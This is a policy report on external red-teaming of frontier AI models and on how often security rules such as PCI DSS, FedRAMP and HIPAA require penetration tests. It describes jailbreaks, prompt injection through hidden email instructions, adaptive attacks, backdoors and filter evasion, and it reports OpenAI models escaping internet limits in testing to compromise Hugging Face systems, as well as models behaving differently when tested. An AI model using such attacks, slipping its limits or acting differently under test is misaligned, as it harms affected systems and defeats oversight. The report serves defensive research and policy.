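# External red-teaming of frontier AI systems: how often to test and who is qualified to do it

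## What external red-teaming is and what a standard for it must settle

External red-teaming is the practice of having people outside an AI developer attack its system to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses. They usually test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The attackers range from government scientists to hired security firms to members of the public. Developers report some of the findings in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for independent outside assessors under certain conditions, and lawmakers in California and Washington have taken up related ideas. There is much less agreement on how often to test and who is qualified to do it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found little consensus on protocols, scope, or what a developer should do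 with the results.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 shows the difficulty. GPT-5.6 is a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming organisations had spent more than a month attacking the safeguards, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had run several rounds of its own testing. Four weeks after launch, OpenAI put updated versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work and its coding tool, Codex.

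There is a fair case that the outside test from June and July still counts for the August models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports new capability tests and gives the new versions the same risk ratings and the same set of safeguards as the old ones. The new versions also did about as well as recent predecessors on OpenAI's in-house jailbreak tests, though OpenAI called those results "directional rather than definitive". But according to the July card, some of Sol's safeguards are classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. OpenAI trains and tunes these classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ, so the August safeguards are probably not quite the ones the outside testers attacked. Finding out whether the difference matters would take more testing, and somebody has to decide whether that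 is worth paying for.

The tested system can come to differ from the released one even before launch. While testing GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, which is a way of getting prohibited output that works across many requests without being redesigned for each. Finding it took six hours of expert effort. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, so UK AISI had found the jailbreak in a different set-up from the one customers got. UK AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

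### Red-teaming and the things people confuse it with

The term "red-teaming" comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy. In computer security, it came to mean exercises in which skilled hackers imitate a real attacker and try to get into a particular target. According to the Georgetown research centre CSET (2025), the meaning loosened so much when AI developers borrowed the term that people disagree about what "breaking" a model means.

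In 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published an early definition in *What is Red Teaming?*. It defined red-teaming as a structured process of probing AI systems and products for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The definition is broad, and the paper's examples vary widely. Microsoft had more than 50 of its own staff attack Bing chat in weekly sprints. OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals, in fields from law to nuclear risk, to probe GPT-4. Google DeepMind had one language model write questions designed to make another fail. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts assessing how much its model could help someone do harm. President Biden's executive order on AI, also from 2023, defined the term in US policy, but President Trump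 revoked the order in January 2025.

A standard needs a narrower definition, so red-teaming here means structured testing in which people or programs act as attackers to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses. Four other activities are closely related to it, and a developer can do any of them well without having done the rest.

| Activity | What the testers do | What a clean result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
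| Red-teaming | Act as attackers against the AI system | Whether a better or more patient attacker would have succeeded |
| Penetration test | Try, with permission, to break into a network or application within an agreed scope | Everything outside the scope, often including how the model responds to manipulation |
| Capability evaluation | Measure what the model can do, often with its refusals reduced | Whether safeguards keep dangerous abilities from misusers |
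| Compliance audit | Check whether the developer followed a law or its own published rules | Whether the model withstands attack |
| Bug bounty | Report flaws for a reward, under a standing offer | How hard anybody tried |

Capability evaluation is the practice most easily confused with red-teaming, and CSET notes that people often use the two terms interchangeably. UK AISI did both on GPT-5.5. To measure capability, it had a version of the model with reduced refusals as well as the launch version. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. UK AISI also attacked the model's safeguards, which produced the six-hour jailbreak. The simulated attack helps estimate how much harm someone could do with the model, while the jailbreak time helps estimate how much work they would need to get past its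 safeguards. A rule that requires only "evaluation by a third party" could be met with a capability score, without any test of the safeguards. Capability scores are also closer to a minimum than a maximum, since UK AISI found that performance was still improving when its runs reached their computing limits.

Penetration testing is older than AI red-teaming and has standard procedures, including rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when. At an October 2024 workshop, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who started out as a penetration tester before moving to machine learning, contrasted this with the improvised process for AI flaws. According to a write-up on Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog, he said that process amounted to writing a research paper and posting it online. The two kinds of testing are also harder to separate for AI agents, which act on other software.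 OpenAI reported that when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it found flaws that combined ordinary software weaknesses with an attack on the model. A tester who examined only the software or only the model could have missed them.

An audit serves a different purpose from red-teaming. It can establish that a developer ran the tests it promised, on the dates it promised, without assessing whether the tests were any good. A developer can also commit to external red-teaming without committing to outside checks of its other tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published safety policies, gave one developer 25% for outside replication of its evaluations because it found a commitment to external red-teaming but none to having third parties run or audit the other tests. More ambitious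 proposals would combine auditing with testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" to mean outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with continuing evaluation of its systems, based on deep access to non-public information. This is much broader than a compliance check, so anyone reading a rule that requires an "audit" should find out which meaning applies.

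Bug bounties are useful mainly because they stay open after the hired testers finish. OpenAI launched one for universal jailbreaks with GPT-5.5. In *GPT 5.5*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company describing it as public, but researchers needed an invitation or a successful application to take part. A submission is solid evidence of a flaw, but a lack of submissions is hard to interpret because nobody records how long people searched without finding anything, or whether they searched at all.

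### Who counts as external

An external tester is a person or organisation outside the developer. This minimal definition leaves open who pays for the testing, who chooses the dates and who decides what to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

Government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI tend to get unusually deep access and don't rely on fees from developers, but they need the developer's permission and, lately, perhaps another government's. In September 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without giving UK AISI pre-release access, and the institute's director said no organisation outside the US had access. Later that month ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies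 to hold new models back from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A standard that required testing by one such institute could therefore suddenly become impossible to meet.

Non-profit evaluators are a smaller group, of which METR is the best known. In March 2026, its staff assessed the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first assessment of its kind, in which outsiders had something like an employee's access to internal systems, staff and documents, far more than testers have when they only send prompts to a finished model.

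Security firms do much of the contract work, but some also publish their own results, which makes them harder to classify. Gray Swan (2026), founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, runs private evaluations for AI developers and a separate public tracker of model risks, which it says it funds itself and controls editorially. It is therefore both a contractor and something closer to a watchdog. It also runs an arena where more than 23,000 people compete to break models, which is about as close as the field has come to testing by the general public.

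Developers also use individual experts, like the 41 OpenAI brought in for GPT-4. They supply knowledge that a security firm may not have, such as virology or election law. OpenAI has since published a white paper on how it recruits and uses them. An expert working alone usually has no way to check what the developer does with the findings.

### The questions a standard has to answer

A standard must first specify what is being tested. Outsiders can attack a bare model, a product with its filters running, or the developer's internal systems, and a result for one does not automatically hold for another. CSET observes that most exercises look at a single model in isolation. Microsoft's work on Bing chat suggests that this can miss risks. The company had already probed the underlying GPT-4 model and listed its risks, but attacking the finished product revealed new ones. Variants of a model raise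 the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* generally treats that model's safety results as good proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same underlying model with more computation behind each answer, and reports separate tests where the company thought the extra computation could change the risk. This seems sensible, but it leaves the developer to judge when its own results carry over. Testing the public interface before launch would also not cover dangers that arise inside the developer's own systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites an incident in which OpenAI models got around limits on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

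When to test depends on what counts as a new system. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with the model on 3 September. By 22 September the card had an appendix for two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and by 29 September it had another for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Developers have their own triggers for deciding which of these changes call for more work. An OpenAI spokesperson once pointed CyberScoop to the company's rule, which focused on new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report did not address. Taken literally, such a rule could miss an update that makes the model easier to jailbreak but no more capable. Resistance to jailbreaks does sometimes decline between versions. OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2, its November 2026 release, after seeing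 regressions, according to a system card passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A standard must say what skills testers need and how to recognise them. Lama Ahmad, who led red-teaming at OpenAI, told the 2024 workshop that there was no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators to trust, and in which areas. The skills needed depend on the area being tested. When UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards in 2025, its team combined AI red-teamers with biosecurity specialists. In its 2023 exercise, Anthropic had biosecurity experts and had to teach them how to jailbreak the model.

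The meaning of a red-teaming result depends on how much access the testers had. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI let UK AISI see the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of its policies, and live feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary attackers get none of this, so a jailbreak that the institute found in hours might take an outsider much longer. Giving testers this access is still reasonable, because they have only weeks, while attackers have as long as the model stays on sale, and inside information is one way to compensate for the shorter time. But a test with this access and a test through the public website are hardly the same measurement, even if both are called external red-teaming. If a rule doesn't specify the access testers must have, the developer will decide.

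The hardest part of a standard is defining what counts as a pass. Requiring that testers find no way through would not work because, as CSET puts it, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does. Good testers also nearly always find something, so the surest way to pass would be to hire weak ones. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) covered a UK AISI review in which every system tested was open to some form of bypass. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with most of the frontier developers, Xander Davies likewise reported a 100% success rate, though he stressed that the attacks had become much harder.

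Counting fixed flaws has a problem too, because blocking one attack doesn't show that the system will resist others. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Under the best attack found, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the safeguards running. After further fixes, it solved none under that same attack. But UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing it ran. OpenAI worked to close the specific ones the institute reported, and the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Davies's observation that attacks are getting harder suggests another measure, the effort a skilled team needs to break the system, but someone would have to choose a number of hours and specify whose hours count.

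An annual test by a certified tester, which a security manager might propose, is an incomplete standard. It sets an interval and a credential but doesn't specify what the tester attacks, with what access, or what result is good enough. Established practice settles much of this in penetration testing, but AI testers still negotiate most of it case by case. The credential and the interval are also less definite than they seem. A certificate covers a particular skill, and breaking into networks, manipulating language models and recognising a dangerous biology answer are separate skills. A developer on OpenAI's release schedule that tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 would have shipped GPT-5.6, its August update, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, dots and GPT-6.2 by the end of November, about five months before the next annual test was due.

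## How attacks on language models differ from attacks on networks and software

One of the five case studies in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) involves a flaw that isn't specific to AI. Microsoft's red team scanned the services used by an AI video-processing system and found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. It had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server contact internal machines that the outsider can't reach directly. The testers uploaded a malicious video file and checked the replies for details of internal resources. The product team then installed a secure version of FFmpeg and cut the component off from the network.

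Testers normally start a network test by finding the machines and services within the agreed scope. They then look for a flaw in one of them and exploit it to prove that it matters. After the owner patches the flaw, the testers repeat the same attack and get a yes-or-no answer on whether it still works.

A test of an email assistant that can read, summarise and forward a user's messages starts in much the same way. The testers list what the assistant can read and do, which roughly corresponds to scanning a network for machines. They can't find a flaw by looking for an outdated version number, so they send the inbox an email with hidden instructions and see whether the assistant summarises the text or obeys it. It may obey on the third try and not on the fourth. If the developer trains the model to ignore that email, the same email will probably fail in the retest, but a differently worded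 one may well succeed. The developer could also remove the assistant's ability to forward messages, which is a fix in the ordinary sense because no wording can make the assistant use a tool it doesn't have.

Microsoft's review covers more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. One team attacked both ordinary software and language models, sometimes in a single operation. In one such combined operation, the testers used prompt injection to make a model write a script, and running the script gave them private user data. Microsoft's own staff did the testing, so the review isn't a study of external red-teaming, and it gives no overall success rate.

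### The attack surface, layer by layer

An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can influence a system or extract something from it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, and its current edition dates from March 2025. It sorts attacks on generative AI partly by what the attacker controls, which may be some of the training data, the model itself, or outside resources that the model will read, such as web pages. Many attackers have only query access, which means they can send the model inputs and see its outputs.

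The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its top-ten lists of software risks, takes a more practical approach. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new list for applications built on large language models (LLMs). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced a separate list for agents. The table matches each layer of an AI system with the control an attacker needs and the nearest risk on either list. The 2026 headings are taken from SC Media.

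| Layer | What an attacker can do there | Control the attacker needs | Nearest listed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant material that changes the model's behaviour, for instance when a trigger phrase appears | Training data | Data and model poisoning |
| Weights, the model's learned parameters | Alter, replace or steal them | The model, or the systems that store it | Supply chain |
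| Fine-tuning access | Use a customisation service to train away refusals | The model | Data and model poisoning |
| Prompt | Jailbreak the model or extract its hidden instructions | Query access | Prompt injection; hidden context exposure |
| Retrieved documents | Hide instructions in them, or poison the search that finds them | Outside resources | Prompt injection; vector and embedding weaknesses |
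| Tools and memory | Misuse the model's permissions, or plant false information for later sessions | Query access or outside resources | Excessive agency; tool misuse; memory and context poisoning |
| Filters | Word a request or an answer so that a classifier misses it | Query access | No entry of its own |
| Hosting | Break into servers or business software, or run up costs | Ordinary intrusion; query access is enough to run up costs | Unbounded consumption; supply chain |

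A tester with only a customer account can test the prompt, the filters and some of the tools, but little of what the table's upper rows cover. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on, survived later safety training. An outside tester who could only send prompts would have to guess the trigger.

The filters row matters because a tester who planned a job directly from the two lists could overlook the classifiers that OpenAI relies on in GPT-5.6. Neither list has a heading for filters, presumably because OWASP treats them as a defence rather than a risk.

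### Text that is both data and instruction

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it looks up as one stretch of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of LLM applications to this, and compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. Developers of language models have tried to imitate this by marking off untrusted text or training the model to give it less authority. But the model still has to read a document to summarise it, so instructions hidden in the document can still affect what the model does.

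Gray Swan ran a public contest in March and April 2025, sponsored by UK AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 frontier models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools and explicit rules, such as a shopping assistant that must not sell a gun to a 14-year-old. Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of them, roughly 3.4%, made an agent break its rules. Contestants succeeded repeatedly against every model. Measured per session, attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time, and instructions hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time. The gap is large, but it isn't a clean comparison because contestants chose their own targets and methods.

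Prompt injection also heads OWASP's list, for the third edition running. The ranking rests more on expert opinion than on recorded cases. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would miss the top ten if OWASP had ranked by incidents alone. OWASP says few clean cases reach public databases because security teams work hard to stop it. That may be right, but the count would also be low if criminals mostly found easier methods. The contest is better evidence that the weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often anyone exploits it outside the contest.

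### Too many inputs to try

A port scanner can try all 65,535 numbered ports on a machine, but nobody can try every input to a language model. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), there are 10^100 possible inputs of just 20 tokens. Ordinary programs also accept endless inputs, but they handle them with a limited amount of code, and a tester who finds a flaw can usually trace it to particular lines. Model weights are much harder to interpret, so a tester who finds one successful attack may have little idea which others would work.

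Testers therefore have to sample, and where they sample matters a lot. Safety training tends to cover fewer kinds of input than the training that gives a model its abilities, so a model may understand a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it in that format. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. A more capable model can understand more formats, which may give an attacker more options. The gap is sometimes small, though. For its Phi-3.5 models, Microsoft did post-training, which includes safety training, only in English, and the team found that refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch.

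### The odds over repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender stereotypes by sending each prompt 50 times and labelling the pictures by hand, since one picture would have been very little evidence.

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is:

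1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack works once in a thousand attempts on average, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts. A tester who stops after 100 has just under a 10% chance of seeing the attack work, but an attacker with a script has no reason to stop at 100.

The formula assumes that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next and that p stays constant. Real attempts depart from these assumptions, which can make success less or more likely than the formula predicts. If a model always refuses a particular prompt, repeating it never works, so a p averaged over many prompts can overstate what repetition achieves. The developer may also notice the attempts and close the account. But p rises if the attacker learns from each refusal. If, for illustration, p starts at 0.1% and doubles after every 100 failures,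 the chance of a success within 500 attempts is about 96%, compared with 39% if p never changes.

The contest organisers kept 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a single query was enough to make a model break its rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours tested, depending on the model, and ten queries were enough for nearly all behaviours on most models. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the figures apply to an attacker with a good collection of proven attacks, not to a beginner. The models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to those on sale now.

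### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, provides the best evidence on attackers who learn. The researchers tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The original evaluations had generally used a fixed set of known attacks or generic automated ones. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using programs that proposed attacks, scored the results and used the most promising ones to produce the next round. The researchers also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

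Most of the defences failed against adaptive attacks. Two of them try to stop prompt injection by making the user's real task more prominent to the model. Fixed attacks had succeeded against these as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a third defence, which trains the model on examples of injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. The most resistant of four filters let through 71% of attacks. On a subset of cases where the researchers could compare methods, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants succeeded every time.

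The comparison between people and programs somewhat overstates how well people do, because it pools the efforts of everyone who took part, and one hired expert might not match them. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attacks ample computing power and did not measure how hard each defence was to break, which matters most to a developer with several layers of safeguards. Many of the defences were academic proposals, and a frontier developer's full set of safeguards should do better. Still, UK AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 shows that skilled attackers can get past stronger safeguards.

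Security researchers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a defence works and has the resources to study it. Nasr and colleagues criticise people testing language models for largely dropping this assumption.

### Fixes that don't stay fixed

When Microsoft's product team replaced FFmpeg, it could say exactly which component had changed. A developer who retrains a model to refuse one attack changes weights that also affect the model's other behaviour. The retraining can miss reworded versions of the attack and disrupt behaviour that was fine before. Later retraining for an unrelated purpose can also bring back the old weakness, because nothing keeps the earlier correction in place. The GPT-6.2 regressions are consistent with this, though they don't show that any particular old jailbreak started working again.

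Microsoft alternated between attacking and repairing its Phi-3 models until they resisted a wide range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that repairs can introduce new risks, and suggest that continuous attack and defence may work better than a single round. Their aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They expect layers of defences to largely contain prompt injection, as they did the buffer overflow, a memory flaw that was widespread in the early 2000s. But containing buffer overflows took many years, and the same paper attributes prompt injection to fundamental limits of language models.

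Developers can apply something like a patch to some parts of an AI system. They can update a filter without changing the model, and even an imperfect filter stops unsophisticated attackers. Restricting the model's permissions is better still. OWASP advises developers to assume that injected instructions will eventually get through, and to limit what the model can do when that happens. Excessive agency, OWASP's term for giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. Reducing it is mostly ordinary software work, and testers can check the result with standard software testing methods.

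### Knowing whether an attack worked

A network tester who opens a file that should have been private has proved that the attack worked. A jailbreak that produces a page of chemistry is harder to score, because the page may be wrong, too vague to use, or no more helpful than a textbook, and someone without training in chemistry can't tell. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, language models judge simple matters such as hate speech well enough, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Microsoft's team has brought in specialists for content that neither its own staff nor a model could assess.

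Another weakness of automated judges is that an attack can fool them along with the target. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the agent contest, an automated judge made the first decision, and contestants could appeal to a human reviewer. This suited scenarios with a clear forbidden act, such as buying the gun. It would work much less well for a biosecurity test, because contestants have little reason to appeal when a judge wrongly credits them with a success.

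A model may also detect that it is being tested. If it recognises that a simulated company isn't real, it might refuse more often than it would with a real customer, which would make its safeguards look better than they are. Ordinary software can also behave differently under test, and malware often lies dormant when it detects an analyst's computer. But somebody wrote that check, and an analyst can find it in the code, whereas a model could develop such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. The backdoor research that Vassilev and colleagues cite shows that a model researchers have deliberately tampered with can look normal throughout a test that never includes its trigger. It doesn't establish how often untampered models change their behaviour under test, or by how much.

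### Cathedral's way into Anthropic

Frontier developers also use ordinary software. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems while taking part in its bug bounty programme. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through flaws in third-party business software. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems, but said the start-up had not reached source code or model weights.

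The episode followed the order of a network test almost exactly. Cathedral found services, identified flaws in them and exploited those flaws. Inc. Russia, drawing on the *Washington Post*, reports that Anthropic switched off the affected services and restored them only after the vendors confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. The dispute that followed was also familiar. Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing all its activity, while Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice.

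TechRadar describes human researchers trying for several days without success before the AI agents got in, but the two attempts had different targets and are not directly comparable. According to Inc. Russia, the people had attacked Anthropic's own software directly, and Cathedral turned to third-party tools only afterwards. Twelve hours is still fast, and a company that schedules its network tests around the pace of human attackers should probably reconsider that schedule.

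Cathedral didn't need to manipulate Claude to get in, so a red-team exercise confined to the model would have missed the whole route. Securing every vendor's software, however, would do nothing to prevent jailbreaks. The two problems are connected because an intruder who copied the model's weights could train away its refusals and run it without the developer's filters. The safeguards examined in earlier jailbreak tests would then no longer protect anyone.

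### Consequences for timing and skills

In network security, a new software version or a newly published flaw is an obvious reason to test. There are more reasons to test AI systems, some of them less obvious. Any text a model reads can act as an instruction, so connecting it to a new source of documents or a new tool calls for another test even if the model itself hasn't changed. Retraining also calls for one, even if its purpose had nothing to do with safety, and the testers should rerun old attacks as well as look for new ones. Results can go out of date even when the system hasn't changed, because, as Vassilev and colleagues note, evaluations measure weaknesses at a particular moment and new attacks can change the assessment. In the agent contest, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses, so a jailbreak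 of one model is a good reason to retest the developer's other models.

The length of a test matters as well as its date. Because a model's outputs vary and attackers learn as they go, a two-day test is not equivalent to a six-week one, even if both count as "annual". Testers also need time to study the safeguards and adapt to them. If they only replay old jailbreaks, they will mainly learn whether the developer has already seen those jailbreaks.

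The results in *The Attacker Moves Second* favour people who can invent attacks for a particular defence, supported by programs that can try more attacks than people can by hand. The team also needs someone who understands sampling well enough to decide how many times to repeat an attempt, and someone who can build scenarios realistic enough that the model is unlikely to treat them as tests. Biologists and chemists are necessary when the model's knowledge of their fields is advanced enough to be dangerous. Bullwinkel and colleagues think testing in these fields may be unnecessary for a small model with only rudimentary knowledge, so a product that was previously tested without specialists may need them for a more capable version.

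Conventional penetration testers are still the right people to examine hosting, permissions and third-party software, and their methods for confirming a repair still work there.

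## Security rules that require a penetration test every year and after major changes

Rules set by outside bodies already require companies that handle card payments, consumer loans or US government data to run penetration tests, usually at least once every twelve months and often again after a major change. Most of these rules also require vulnerability scans, in which a program checks machines for publicly known flaws. Scans are much cheaper than penetration tests and happen more often.

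### What the rules require

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Version 4.0.1 requires penetration tests from both inside and outside the company's network at least every 12 months and after any significant upgrade or change, according to the copy of the text in WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed* and *11.4.3 External penetration testing is performed*.

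Many companies isolate their card data so that the standard covers less of their network. Service providers, which handle card data for other businesses, must penetration-test the controls that isolate it every six months and after any change to them, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls under PCI*. The standard also requires quarterly scans. According to Penetrify (2026), a security testing vendor, only an Approved Scanning Vendor may do the external ones.

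New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies in the state. *Section 500.5* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires these companies to test their systems from inside and outside at least once a year. They must also scan their systems at a frequency based on their own risk assessments, and promptly after a material system change. An older version of the rule, in Proteus Cyber's *Penetration Testing and Vulnerability Assessments*, let companies with effective continuous monitoring skip the annual test, but the current version does not.

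The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Safeguards Rule lets lenders and other financial businesses outside banking choose between continuous monitoring and periodic testing. The rule used to require regular testing without naming an interval, according to the FTC's *Standards for Safeguarding Customer Information* (2021). Under the present text in eCFR's *§ 314.4 Elements*, a company without effective continuous monitoring must do a penetration test every year and vulnerability assessments every six months. It must also do another vulnerability assessment, but not another penetration test, after a material change to its operations or when it has reason to know of circumstances that may materially affect its security programme.

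FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use, is changing substantially. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) describes new certification classes, from a transitional Class A up to Class D, which replaces the old "High" level. For Rev5, the older of two routes to approval, FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an outside assessor to cover certain controls every year, including penetration testing and, for Classes C and D, red-team exercises. Other controls can wait up to three years, but the next assessment must include any that failed.

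The newer route, 20x, left its pilot stage in June, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Its yearly assessment covers a set of Key Security Indicators, and the assessment rules don't mention a penetration test by name. This difference from Rev5 will matter more over time, because Crowell & Moring expects Rev5 status to end by the end of 2028 (*Time for a Change*, 2026).

US hospitals and health insurers do not yet have a fixed interval for penetration tests. In January 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed an update to the security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027* lists penetration tests at least every 12 months and scans at least every six among the proposed requirements. The government now classes the update as a "long-term action", and HHS's *HIPAA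 Security Rule NPRM* confirms that the existing rule still applies. HHS issued a final HIPAA rule on 16 November 2026, but it concerns privacy and patients' access to records, according to National Law Review's *HHS Issues Long-Awaited HIPAA Privacy Rule Updates to Enhance Coordination of Care* (2026).

CIP-010, a power grid standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires vulnerability assessments but not penetration tests. Operators of the more important control systems must do an assessment every 15 months, which can be a review on paper. For the highest-impact systems, they must also do an active assessment, which probes the equipment itself, every 36 months where technically feasible. They can use a test environment, probably because probing live grid equipment could disrupt it. They must also actively assess new equipment before connecting it to the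 live system, with a few exceptions such as like-for-like replacements.

| Rule | Penetration test | Scans and other assessments | Events that call for more | Who may test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Every 12 months; every 6 for service providers' network separation | Scans every 3 months | Significant infrastructure or application change | Qualified insider or outsider, organisationally independent |
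| New York section 500.5 | Every year | Scans, at a frequency from the risk assessment | Material system change (scans only) | Qualified insider or outsider |
| FTC Safeguards Rule | Every year, unless continuous monitoring is effective | Vulnerability assessments every 6 months, with the same exception | Material change or other relevant circumstances (vulnerability assessments only) | Qualified staff of the company, an affiliate or a service provider |
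| FedRAMP, Rev5 route | Every year | All controls within 3 years | Significant change, with duties that depend on its type | Assessor that FedRAMP recognises |
| HIPAA proposal, not in force | Every 12 months | Scans every 6 months | Higher risk in the company's own analysis | "Qualified person" |
| NERC CIP-010 | None | Assessment every 15 months; active assessment every 36 for high-impact systems | New equipment, before connection | No stated qualification |

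More general standards leave the interval to the organisation. NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, includes a penetration-testing control, CA-8, which leaves a blank for the organisation to fill in how often it tests. FedRAMP's Rev5 rules in effect fill in that blank with one year. NIST SP 800-115, a 2008 guide to security testing, advises organisations to set the frequency in their own assessment policy. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, requires organisations to assess their risks and choose suitable controls, but sets no interval for penetration tests. A customer therefore can't tell from an ISO 27001 certificate when the system last had a penetration test, or whether it ever had one.

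### Deciding whether a change is significant

The testing requirement in PCI DSS used to give examples of a significant change, such as an operating system upgrade or a new web server. GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing* notes that version 4.0 dropped them, and suggests this may have been because people would have treated any list as complete. The standard's introductory pages list kinds of change that a company must consider, including new hardware and new flows of card data. But the company still decides whether a change is significant, and it has to pay for another test if it decides that it is.

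FedRAMP uses NIST's definition of a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". That definition does little to settle individual cases, so FedRAMP also has a procedure for classifying changes. Under the older process in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, the cloud provider and the government official responsible for the authorisation met and agreed how to classify the change. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the provider classifies it alone but must keep records of its reasoning for FedRAMP to inspect.

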